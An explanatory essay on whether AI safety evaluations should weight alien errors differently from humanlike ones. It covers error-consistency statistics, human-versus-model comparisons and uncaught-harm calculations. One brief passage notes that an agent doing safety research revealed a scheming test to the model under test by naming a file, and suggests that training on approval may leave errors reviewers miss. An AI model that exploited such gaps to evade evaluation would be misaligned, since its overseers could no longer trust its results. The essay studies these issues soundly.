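# Should safety evaluations weight alien AI errors differently from humanlike ones?

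## What makes an AI error alien, and what would it mean to weight it differently?

Developers, regulators and outside researchers use safety evaluations to test how often and how badly an AI system fails. The main result is usually an error rate, which evaluators often compare with the rate for people doing the same work. This rate gives every error the same weight. Researchers disagree about whether it should, because AI systems sometimes fail in ways that people hardly ever do.

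Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, trained a program to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog and tested it on 18,500 pictures from the web. It got 4,280 of them (23%) wrong, and in 1,843 of those cases it labelled a cat as a breed of dog or a dog as a breed of cat. A hypothetical second program that also got 4,280 pictures wrong, but only by confusing lookalike breeds such as huskies and malamutes, would have the same error rate, yet hardly anyone would think the two programs equally good. It is fairly clear how to supervise the second program, by having someone recheck the lookalike breeds, but much less clear which pictures to recheck for the first.

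The aggregate error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, so it counts every error equally. It leaves out error shape, which is which errors a system makes, on which inputs, how severe they are, and how they cluster across cases and copies of the system. An error is humanlike if a competent person doing the same task might plausibly make it, and alien if such a person would almost never make it.

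In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give a good example of an alien error. They had leading models of late 2025 write a web app for practising chess endgames. The models could produce hundreds of valid lines of code for a board with draggable pieces, but they most often filled the board with positions that the rules of chess do not allow. Mineault and colleagues call the result "not merely wrong; it's alien." A novice programmer might have botched the dragging but would have checked that the app let you practise endgames.

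Whether an error is alien is separate from how much harm it does. A cat labelled as a dog hurts nobody, while a missed melanoma can kill, and dermatologists do miss melanomas. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates blur this distinction when they move from pets to medicine. For skin lesions and prostate tissue, they count any confusion of malignant with benign as a "non-human" error, though they concede that people make some of these errors too. This sorts errors by severity rather than by whether people make them. Evaluators can already give more weight to errors that do more damage, so the question is whether an error should get extra weight for being alien.

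### Scattered and confident?

One reason to weight alien errors differently is that people have spent centuries building checks around human mistakes, and those checks may not work for alien ones. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, give the examples of casinos that rotate their dealers and hospital staff who count the instruments after surgery. Such checks work because human mistakes follow a pattern. They come at the edge of what a person knows, they cluster (one calculus mistake probably means more of them), they get worse with fatigue, and the person will often say "I don't know". Large language models, on their account, make mistakes at seemingly random points across all subjects, as readily about whether cabbages eat goats as about calculus, and state wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

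This essay's evidence is a handful of anecdotes. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of the oddities are humanlike. For example, models give different answers when a question is reworded, as people do in opinion polls.

Results on abstract puzzles count against the claim about scatter. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to problems in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each wrong answer, they looked for a program that reproduced it but differed from the correct program by only a few lines. They found one for about half of the errors in each group. Both people and models had oversimplified the rule or fitted it to only some of the examples. So a good share of the machine errors on this task are not random, though the method doesn't explain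 the other half.

Whether errors look scattered also depends on how one sorts them. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on recordings that contain no speech. One widely used version produced words on 62% of 42 clips of room tone and 97% of 600 clips of music, yet its word error rate on clean English speech was 3.5%. Human typists don't transcribe words when no one is speaking. Whisper's errors would probably look random if sorted by subject matter, since it might add "thank you for watching" to anything, but they cluster in recordings without speech.

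Since the essay came out, "just as confident when wrong" has come to look like too strong a description of AI models, though not a baseless one. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models carry out tasks as agents, using tools over many steps, and then rate their own confidence. Recent models' stated confidence matches their actual success rate noticeably better than earlier models' did. But the ratings still separate successes from failures unevenly. On this measure, models generally improved on a customer-service benchmark but not noticeably on one for general assistants.

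### Strange error

*Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023), a philosophy paper, defines a narrower notion, strange error, by two conditions. The first, subtlety, means that the error results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant to the task. The second, radicality, means that people would find the output radically wrong if they knew the truth. In the paper's medical example, a system trained on brain images chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses. Because of some inscrutable pattern in the data, it diagnoses meningitis in a patient who has a brain tumour.

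They think radical errors require many possible answers. If a system can only output "disease" or "no disease", it is not clear that a mistake could be radical. When there are many possible answers, people and models may rank them differently. A person who fails to recognise an elephant might guess hippopotamus, but a model's next-best label might be something in which a person could see no resemblance to an elephant. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives a similar example with an invented character, Roger, who calls a cube a hippopotamus.

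A good neurologist might mistake a cancer for meningitis, because some cancers spread along the membranes around the brain and can look a lot like meningitis on a scan. The imagined error in the tumour example is strange because nothing a neurologist would look at explains it. The same wrong label could therefore be humanlike for one patient and alien for another, and an evaluator who sees only the labels cannot tell which it is.

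Plenty of alien errors are not strange in this sense. Whisper's invented sentences, for example, fail the subtlety condition because anyone can hear that a recording is silent. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that nobody can foresee what strange errors will look like or how bad they will be, because there is no theory of how such models go wrong. That is plausible when people cannot see the trigger, but it does not apply to alien errors in general. Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper falls back on, in 100 languages, and an operator with a silence detector knows quite well when to expect them.

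### Unfamiliar, shared, unforeseen

Errors can be unfamiliar, hard to anticipate, or shared across copies of a model, and these are three different properties. They are easy to conflate, as when Mineault and colleagues go from "alien" to "unpredictable" within two sentences. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI agents that do safety research, draws more careful distinctions. It lists "alien mistakes" separately from correlated outputs, which come from shared weights and training data, and from errors that reviewers are unlikely to catch. Its example of an alien mistake is an agent naming a file scheming_test.py, which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, but the mistake is trivial to fix once somebody thinks of it.

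Examples with only one of the properties are a little artificial, but they can be built.

Start with an error that is unfamiliar and nothing else. A transcription program, on an unlucky random draw, gets stuck and types one word three hundred times. No typist does that. But the operators know about the problem and catch it with a length limit, and because the draw differs from run to run, other copies get through the same recording without trouble. (The real Whisper also gets stuck like this. In Zolkepli's tests it ran without random draws, so identical copies should get stuck on the same clips.)

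An error can also be shared even if it is familiar and expected. A thousand phones running one fixed breed classifier will all mislabel the same husky as a malamute. People also confuse the two breeds, and everyone involved knows this.

An error can be hard to anticipate without being alien in other ways. Suppose a shop's refund policy contains a clause with two readings, and an AI agent handling a claim takes the wrong one. Nobody anticipated the error because nobody, including the people who drafted the policy, had noticed the ambiguity. But a competent clerk might have made the same mistake, and copies of the agent split between the readings about as clerks working separately would.

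Repeated runs are one way to separate shared errors from the rest. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's error into bias, which pulls it towards the same wrong answer in run after run, and variance, which changes between runs and which a fresh attempt often fixes. Two agents could each fail 10% of the time, but one might fail on the same tenth of the tasks whenever it runs, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any task. Rabanser and colleagues score this consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ across tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on each task. The agent with fixed failures scores 1 and the other scores 0.64. If ten copies of the first agent attempt one of its bad tasks, all ten fail, whereas the chance that ten independent runs of the second all fail is one in ten billion.

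The properties can even conflict. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to remove the errors people notice, leaving ones that resemble the errors people overlook. If so, some of the errors a reviewer is most likely to miss will look ordinary.

### What "weighting differently" can mean

The most literal meaning is a larger penalty per error. If a system makes $H$ humanlike errors and $A$ alien ones in $N$ cases, the score becomes

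$$\frac{H + kA}{N}$$

for some $k$ greater than 1. With $k = 3$, the real pet classifier goes from 23% to 43%, while the imagined one that never confuses species stays at 23%. The number $k$ is an exchange rate: at 3, an evaluator would put up with three extra husky-for-malamute errors to get rid of one cat-for-dog. The formula gives no help in choosing it, and the right choice presumably varies with the use. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which sets out requirements for evaluating legal AI tools, asks for a measure of how AI error differs from typical human error in addition to the error rate. It would also let users set their own thresholds, since a fabricated citation matters less in an exploratory memo than in a court filing. Schneier and Sanders suggest a penalty of this kind for training, where models would lose more for less intelligible mistakes. Standard training of classifiers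 makes no such distinction. As Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates point out, the usual loss function depends only on the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, however silly the wrong one was.

Under a penalty, enough good performance elsewhere can offset any number of alien errors. A limit rules that out. Rabanser and colleagues average their scores for consistency, robustness and predictability into one number but treat safety as a separate hard constraint, because an average could make an agent look fine even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their constraint limits the severity of errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a limit on strangeness, which they trace to Humphreys. Evaluators would use people's judgements of similarity to measure how far an output lies from the truth, and accept a model only if no input ever produces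 an output beyond some threshold. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite amount of testing can establish that there is no such input, and that the rule would probably reject accurate models that are occasionally strange in favour of less accurate ones that are not. The first objection seems decisive against requiring that no input ever crosses the threshold, but not against limiting how often alien errors occur, which testers can at least estimate. The second applies to both rules, since any limit on alien errors means giving up some accuracy.

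Alternatively, an evaluator could count an alien error the same as any other, but let it change what they believe about errors that have not shown up yet.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An exam samples a tiny fraction of the possible questions, and it works on people because they misunderstand things in a small number of structured ways. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it can pass those questions without having the concept. They tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models defined the concept correctly 94% of the time, but after a correct definition they still got 40% of the tasks wrong when they had to produce or edit an example. The models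 are old now, so the figures are dated, but the reasoning still applies. It is weaker where it assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, since some students can recite definitions they can't apply. Still, an error that no person would make is a reason to doubt the model's passes as well as an additional failure.

The Good-Turing estimate, a method from statistics, can roughly quantify the doubt about undiscovered kinds of failure. It divides the number of kinds of failure that testers have seen exactly once by the number of test sessions to estimate the chance that the next session will bring a new kind. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which every encounter turns up one of 20 equally common bugs. After 100 encounters, all 20 had appeared in about 89% of the samples, and the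 estimate still averaged 0.6%, so it errs slightly on the side of caution.

A single estimate can also be too low by chance, and the guarantee that goes with it is loose. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses this upper bound as a baseline, where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once, $t$ the number of sessions and $\delta$ the accepted chance of being wrong:

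$$\frac{f_1}{t} + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{t}}$$

Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions and see three kinds of failure once each. The estimate is 0.3%, but the 95% confidence bound is about 16%. Reducing the added margin to 1.6 percentage points takes 100,000 sessions.

The estimate also rises by the same amount whether a failure seen once is alien or humanlike. An alien error deserves extra weight as evidence only if alien errors come in more kinds than humanlike ones and each kind is rarer, so that seeing one means there are probably many more to come.

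## Do AI systems really err differently from people?

Evaluators can weight alien errors differently only if they can tell them apart from humanlike ones. A few odd examples don't show how common alien errors are. Better evidence comes from experiments that give people and AI systems the same items and compare their answers item by item. Vision researchers began this work to find out whether neural networks recognise objects the way people do, and others have since extended it to language models.

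### Measuring agreement on errors

The simplest measure, error consistency, records only whether an observer's answer was right, not what the answer was. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, based it on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree more often than they would by chance.

The first step is to count how often two observers, say a person and a program, are both right or both wrong on the same case. Call this share $p_{obs}$. Two accurate observers will agree on most cases anyway, simply because both are usually right. So the second step works out how often they would agree if their errors fell independently. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$, that is

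$$p_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Suppose two observers each get 90 of 100 pictures right. The agreement expected by chance is 0.82, which is 0.81 for both being right plus 0.01 for both being wrong. If they agree on 90 pictures, they share five of their ten errors, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Independent observers would share only one error on average, for a kappa of 0. If the two observers shared none, kappa would be about −0.11, yet they would still agree on 80 pictures, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that they make the same errors.

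*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model in which one observer copies the other's result on some cases and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of copied cases, so a kappa of 0.44 corresponds to copying on 44% of the pictures.

Two observers can have a kappa of 1 and still make very different mistakes. For example, two programs might fail on exactly the same photographs of bears, but one calls the bears cats and the other calls them books. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, proposes a second measure, misclassification agreement. This measure computes kappa on the wrong labels, using only the cases that both observers got wrong. If two observers share 50 errors and give the same wrong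 label on 30 of them, their agreement is 0.6. If chance alone would produce 0.2, given how often each observer uses each label, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

Unlike both of those measures, class-level error divergence, from the same paper, can compare observers who saw different images. For each true class, it tabulates each observer's wrong labels, so one person's errors on bears might be 70% "dog" and 30% "cat". It then compares the two observers' proportions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions match and grows as they differ. The final score is the sum across classes, with more weight on classes with more errors. Researchers can apply this measure to old results for which only the totals survive, but it can't show whether two observers got the same image wrong.

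None of these measures counts alien errors directly. Two radiologists who each miss 5% of tumours, but in different patients, could have a kappa near zero even though all their errors are humanlike. A low score between a machine and one person may only reflect variation among people, so interpreting it requires a comparison with scores between people.

### Distorted pictures

The first such comparisons made machine vision look quite alien. Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. A common network called ResNet-50 scored 0.068 against people. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080, so years of progress in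 accuracy had not made the errors any more humanlike on this test. (The networks agreed with one another more than people did.)

The evidence became more mixed a year later. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered images. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most sets. On five sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, the more accurate models also made more humanlike errors, especially those trained on very large datasets. On the other twelve, which included noisy, rotated and falsely coloured images, the more accurate models did not make more humanlike errors. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reviewed this and other evidence in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*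 and called the networks promising but not yet adequate as models of how people recognise objects.

Averages over many distortions can mislead, however. There is no obvious way to say whether a given blur distorts a picture more than a given amount of noise, and a picture that nobody can recognise reveals nothing about shared errors. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, deal with this by ranking distortions according to how much they hurt human accuracy. They reused 14 of the 17 image sets, which gave them 65 distortion conditions, each a single type of distortion at a single strength, with four people per condition. They converted each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which stretches out the differences near 100%, and scored each condition as

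$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}$$

Here $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the average converted accuracies on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation for the undistorted ones. The undistorted images averaged 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that cut people's accuracy to 50% would therefore score about −7.6.

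A clustering method sorted the scores into four regimes. The reference regime contains images with little or no distortion. In the near regime, people lose a moderate amount of accuracy, and in the far regime they lose much more but still do better than chance. In the extreme regime, which contains 11 of the 65 conditions, they do no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues then tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring patches; vision transformers, which can relate distant patches directly; and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They averaged each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same figure for pairs of people. In the near regime, vision-language models and convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers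 did. In the far regime, vision-language models and vision transformers scored about the same, and both erred more like people than convolutional networks did. The reference regime produced too few errors for a good comparison, and the extreme regime was uninformative because people no longer agreed with each other.

No model approached the overall agreement between people. On mildly degraded pictures (the near regime), people shared more of their failures with each other than with the models, but several models came close to the human level on the other part of the score, misclassification agreement. So when a person and a model both fail on one of these pictures, they often give the same wrong answer, and they differ more in which pictures they fail on.

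The human data also show why it helps to have several measures. When images lost most of their contrast, people mostly got the same images wrong but gave different wrong answers. When Xu and colleagues used class-level error divergence to compare people's mistakes across conditions, conditions of similar difficulty produced much more similar mistakes than conditions with the same type of distortion. This was clearest for mild distortions, while some severe conditions of the same type did produce similar mistakes.

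Most of these 31 models are several years old, and the study can't separate the effects of a model's design from those of its training data. Some evidence on newer systems comes from scene description. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models* (2026) reports that multimodal language models miss, misidentify and invent objects less often than their predecessors. The only type of error that remains significant is basing descriptions on different parts of the image than people do.

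### Language models and exam questions

Language models' mistakes resemble people's more closely, at least among models of middling ability. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, but both people and models often get this wrong. The choice of food should be irrelevant, but 79% of people gave the right answer for coffee and fewer than 1% did for stew.

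Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, people's accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly an open model, gemma-4-12b, favoured the right answer. The correlation was weaker on individual questions, at 0.40 in a follow-up that varied only details such as the food. In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong once were 3.84 times likelier to get it wrong again, so inattention doesn't explain the human errors.

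The strongest models resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%. Avoiding those mistakes is hardly a reason to mark the models down, and this finding doesn't show whether the errors they still made were alien.

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared the wrong answers that language models and students chose on 3,202 four-option exam questions. When their largest model picked a wrong letter, it matched the students' most common wrong answer 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the wrong options. The figure fell to 43% when the researchers instead scored the text of each option separately, so part of the resemblance depends on the format. Multiple-choice exams also leave little room for alien errors, because good test writers choose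 wrong options that tempt students.

Free answers leave more room for odd mistakes, but in one test people made the odder ones. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), people and models formed plurals of invented words. Both sometimes wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus", but only people turned "fomputer" into "computer" or added a stray "yes". But of the four languages tested, English was the hardest for people and Catalan for models. As with the distorted pictures, people and models made similar kinds of mistakes in different places.

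In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 21 models on four exams with difficulty ratings from real test-takers. They treated the models as a class of students and estimated how hard each question was for the models. Their method assumes that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)})$.

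| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for models and for people | Hardest third for people: questions that over 90% of models got right | Easiest third for people: questions that most models got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT maths | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

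The correlations are low, but much of the mismatch comes from questions that people find hard and models find easy. On the medical exam, about three-quarters of the questions were each answered correctly by over 90% of the models, so difficulty for the models varied little, which limits any correlation. The last column comes closest to a count of alien errors, and it is nearly empty. However, it includes a question only if most of the 21 models fail it, so it misses odd errors peculiar to one model.

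Exam questions are also tidier than most real work. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated marking of short written answers, finds mismatches in both directions between what is hard for human markers and what is hard for language models. Some items that human markers score consistently are hard for the models, which the paper attributes partly to children's spelling and to the way models break words into pieces.

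These results do not support Schneier and Sanders's claim that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points, if that means the mistakes have no pattern. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) also found a pattern when it had vision-language models list the objects in the same images several times. The models tended to miss the same objects each time. If omissions were random, every object would have the same chance of appearing in each list, but the paper rejected this hypothesis for all 12 combinations of model and dataset it checked. Invented objects also recurred, though less reliably in some cases.

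A weaker version of the claim still holds. How hard people find a task predicts only some of models' errors, so those errors may well look random to an overseer who expects models to struggle where people do.

### When kappa misleads

Kappa is least reliable for the most accurate systems. Suppose two observers each get 99 of 100 pictures right. Kappa is 1 if they fail on the same picture and about −0.01 if they fail on different ones. Kappa is undefined when neither observer makes any errors, and it is always 0 when only one of them is perfect.

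In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, on items hard enough to keep accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. Those accuracy levels are hard to meet in safety evaluations, because a system that is nearly ready for use should fail much less often. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between individual models did not. Xu and colleagues' 2026 study uses the same human data, so its comparisons of whole families are probably more reliable than its ranking of any one model.

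Unequal accuracy also limits kappa, so a low score may just mean that the model is more accurate than people. On the everyday scenarios, the average person is right 71% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 is right 90% of the time. Even if a person with that average accuracy made every one of the model's errors, kappa could not exceed about 0.43.

People also err differently from each other. A human-human kappa of 0.331 means, roughly, that it is as if one person had copied another's results on only a third of the images. Xu and colleagues found that people tend to fail on the same images when the distortion is mild, but their errors differ more from person to person as it gets worse. A model that disagrees with four observers might agree with a fifth. To find out whether an error is alien, an evaluator would do better to show many competent people the items the system got wrong and see whether any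 of them make the same mistake.

Similar errors do not prove similar processing. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but return the same result. Studdiford and Lupyan tried to address this problem by disabling parts of gemma-4-12b. Its answers became much less like people's when they disabled the components most sensitive to incidental content, such as whether a scenario mentions a painting or a mountain. Disabling the components that track abstract relations, such as "north of", had less effect. They conclude that people, like the model, rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. But they could not run the same experiment on people, so their conclusion about people rests on the similarity in behaviour.

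In Xu and colleagues' study, convolutional networks were among the models closest to people on mildly distorted images. This may be because texture and shape still went together in those images, so a network that relied on texture and a person who relied on shape could make many of the same mistakes. Under heavy blur or noise, the networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero, which tests on mild distortions alone would not have revealed.

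## Why might an average error rate be the wrong target, and why might it be the right one?

People and AI systems often fail on different cases, but that alone is no reason to score their failures differently. A wrong diagnosis does a patient the same damage whether or not a doctor might have made it. If evaluators care about damage, the natural approach is to weight each error by its severity, add up the results, and prefer the system with the lower total.

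Suppose a hospital is choosing between two diagnostic systems. Per 1,000 patients, the first makes 10 errors, all alien, and the second makes 20, all humanlike. Every error is equally serious, and nobody catches any of them. If the hospital counts each alien error three times, the first system scores 30 and the second 20. So it buys the second, and ten more patients in every thousand come to harm, with no obvious benefit to anyone. A patient who knew these figures, but not which patients would be harmed, would choose the first system. Under positive risk balance, a similar criterion in the car industry, an automated system is acceptable if it causes less total harm than the humans it replaces.

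A lower average error rate doesn't make everyone better off. If the two systems fail on different patients, choosing the first spares 20 people and harms 10 whom the second would have diagnosed correctly. Those 10 have a legitimate complaint, but they would have the same one if the first system's errors were humanlike. Their complaint is more serious if someone could have predicted who they would be, for example because they all belong to one ethnic group. An evaluator can address this by reporting error rates for each group, without deciding whether any of the errors are alien.

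### Roger and the hippopotamus

The main philosophical argument against relying on error rates is an objection to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. A reliabilist judges a doctor or a program by its track record. Paul Humphreys invented a character, Roger, who is nearly always right about which photographs show cubes but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks this error should make us less confident that Roger's beliefs about cubes are justified, even if it happens too rarely to affect his success rate.

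Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the argument to medicine. An oncologist judges a cancer patient eligible for chemotherapy, and an AI system with the same data judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 past cases and the AI in 990. A reliabilist would conclude that the AI's verdict is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that justification also depends on what the errors are like. We can ignore this when we judge a human expert, they argue, because we make the same sorts of errors ourselves and already know roughly what to expect, whereas we would have to find out what sorts of errors a model makes.

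Their example doesn't fit the argument very well, because it has only two possible answers, and by their own account it is unclear how an error could be radical in that case. The error counts are also quite informative. If the two sets of errors are independent, then in every 1,000 cases the AI will be right and the oncologist wrong about 49.5 times, and the reverse will happen about 9.5 times. So the AI will be right in about 84% of their disagreements. That is well short of 99%, but without other information about the patient it is a good reason to side with the AI.

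Roger is the better example, though part of our reaction to him may be about severity. Humphreys himself says that success needs to be "balanced with the severity of the errors" (quoted in Durán, 2025, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*). To take severity out, suppose Roger sorts parcels and sends everything he doesn't call a cube to the same reject pile. Calling a cube a hippopotamus then does exactly as much harm as calling it a brick. Most people would probably still trust him less for the hippopotamus, so our reaction seems to be about more than severity.

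The remaining worry is about untested cases. Someone who mistakes a cube for a brick is evidently looking at its shape and will probably cope if the lighting changes. Nobody knows what Roger is looking at, so he might make more errors in new lighting. That is a good reason to test him under more conditions, but not to give an error more weight once it has happened. If Roger went on to get 999 of 1,000 cubes right in every kind of light, it would be odd to mark him down further for mistaking a cube for a hippopotamus.

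Humphreys calls these cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors", and on Durán's reading he goes further, holding that even one can justify withdrawing trust in an algorithm. Durán points out that Humphreys gives no test for telling them apart from ordinary errors. Durán's own first example is a face-recognition program that names the wrong suspect for a crime. Eyewitnesses make that mistake too, so the category seems to depend on how much is at stake rather than on how alien the error is.

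Durán defends reliabilism by asking what users should do after such an error. He says they should first run the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, the fault is probably systematic, and they should work out when it occurs and stop trusting the program under those conditions only. A program that misidentifies people in surgical masks may still be fine on bare faces. This seems sensible, although a program with no randomness will repeat every error it makes, and some failures don't allow a second run. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up after about 37 seconds of its first flight because its guidance software tried to store a number too big for the space allotted to it. The software had worked properly on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently, so that record didn't show the software would work on the new rocket.

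Durán worries that withdrawing trust over a single error may do more harm than good. In one of his examples, BenevolentAI's system identified an arthritis drug, baricitinib, as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug worked well, but it also makes people more susceptible to viruses such as herpes, which is particularly dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. He would keep relying on the system for other patients.

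### Uncaught harm

A better argument against the average is that an error does no harm if somebody catches it in time. AI systems and doctors both have overseers, meaning people or institutions that check their outputs and can correct or stop them. The catch rate is the share of errors that overseers notice and correct before they do harm. It may differ between types of error, so the harm that remains is

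$$\text{uncaught harm} = \sum_i f_i \, s_i \, (1 - c_i)$$

where $f_i$ is how often errors of type $i$ occur, $s_i$ is how severe they are, and $c_i$ is their catch rate.

Take the oncologist and the AI again, and suppose that all errors are equally severe and that colleagues and follow-up tests catch 90% of the oncologist's. Of the oncologist's 50 errors per 1,000 patients, 5 get through. The AI makes only 10 errors, so it does less harm if overseers catch more than half of them. The threshold depends heavily on how well overseers catch the oncologist's errors:

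| Catch rate for the oncologist's errors | Oncologist's uncaught errors per 1,000 patients | Catch rate the AI must exceed to do less harm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0% |
| 90% | 5 | 50% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 75% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 95% |

If fewer than 80% of people's errors are caught, the AI does less harm even if none of its own are. So the AI's lower error rate is most valuable where people's errors go unchecked, and it could matter little in a hospital with very good checks on its doctors. The threshold also depends on how severe the errors are. If the AI's errors were twice as severe, more than 75% of them would have to be caught in the second row for the AI to do less harm.

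The average can also mislead developers about which errors to fix. Suppose six of the AI's ten errors are humanlike and four are alien, and that 90% of humanlike errors are caught but only 20% of alien ones. On average, 0.6 humanlike errors and 3.2 alien ones get through. The alien errors are 40% of the total but cause 84% of the harm from uncaught errors, and each one adds as much to that harm as eight humanlike ones.

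This factor of eight comes entirely from the catch rates, and with other catch rates it could be less than one. Anyone who glances at the photograph will catch Roger's hippopotamus. If overseers caught 99% of errors like that, each would count a tenth as much as a humanlike one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs's imagined diagnosis of meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour is more worrying, because it looks sensible to someone who doesn't know the truth.

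An extra penalty for strangeness would count the same problem twice. In this example the AI lets through 3.8 errors per 1,000 patients and the oncologist 5, so the AI is the better choice. If the evaluator triples the weight of alien errors, the AI's score rises to 10.2 and the evaluator chooses the oncologist, so 1.2 more patients per 1,000 come to harm. Alien errors were a concern because overseers might miss them, and the score of 3.8 already included that.

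The exception is when nobody knows the catch rates, as may well be true of a new system. An evaluator who just counts errors then in effect assumes that overseers catch alien and humanlike errors equally often. A penalty on alien errors can serve as a rough correction until somebody measures the real rates, but its size should be limited. In the worst case, overseers never catch an alien error. If they catch a share $c_h$ of equally severe humanlike errors, an alien error then counts for $1/(1-c_h)$ times as much as a humanlike one. That factor is 10 if they catch 90% of humanlike errors but only 2 if they catch half, so tripling the weight of alien errors would be too much at the lower rate, even in the worst case. If nobody checks anything, the factor is 1 and differences in catch rates give no reason for a penalty.

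The formula leaves out the time that checking takes and the harm done when overseers overturn correct answers. It also assumes that harms simply add up, so that a hundred failures in one morning are no worse than a hundred spread over a year.

### Detection and controllability ratings

For decades, safety engineers have taken into account the chance of catching a failure. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process could fail and rates each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000 (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*). The detection rating plays the same role as $1 - c_i$ in the formula for uncaught harm. Hospitals still use this method, and *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital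 redesign* applies it to the handling of tissue samples that surgeons send to pathologists during an operation.

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, has a similar rating called controllability, which engineers combine with severity and exposure to decide how much mitigation each hazard needs (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). It rates how well the driver can control the situation, in four classes from generally controllable to difficult or impossible to control (Electronic Design, *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*). If a component's failure could kill someone, but the situation has only a medium probability and drivers can normally control it, the component needs safety level B on a scale where D is the strictest.

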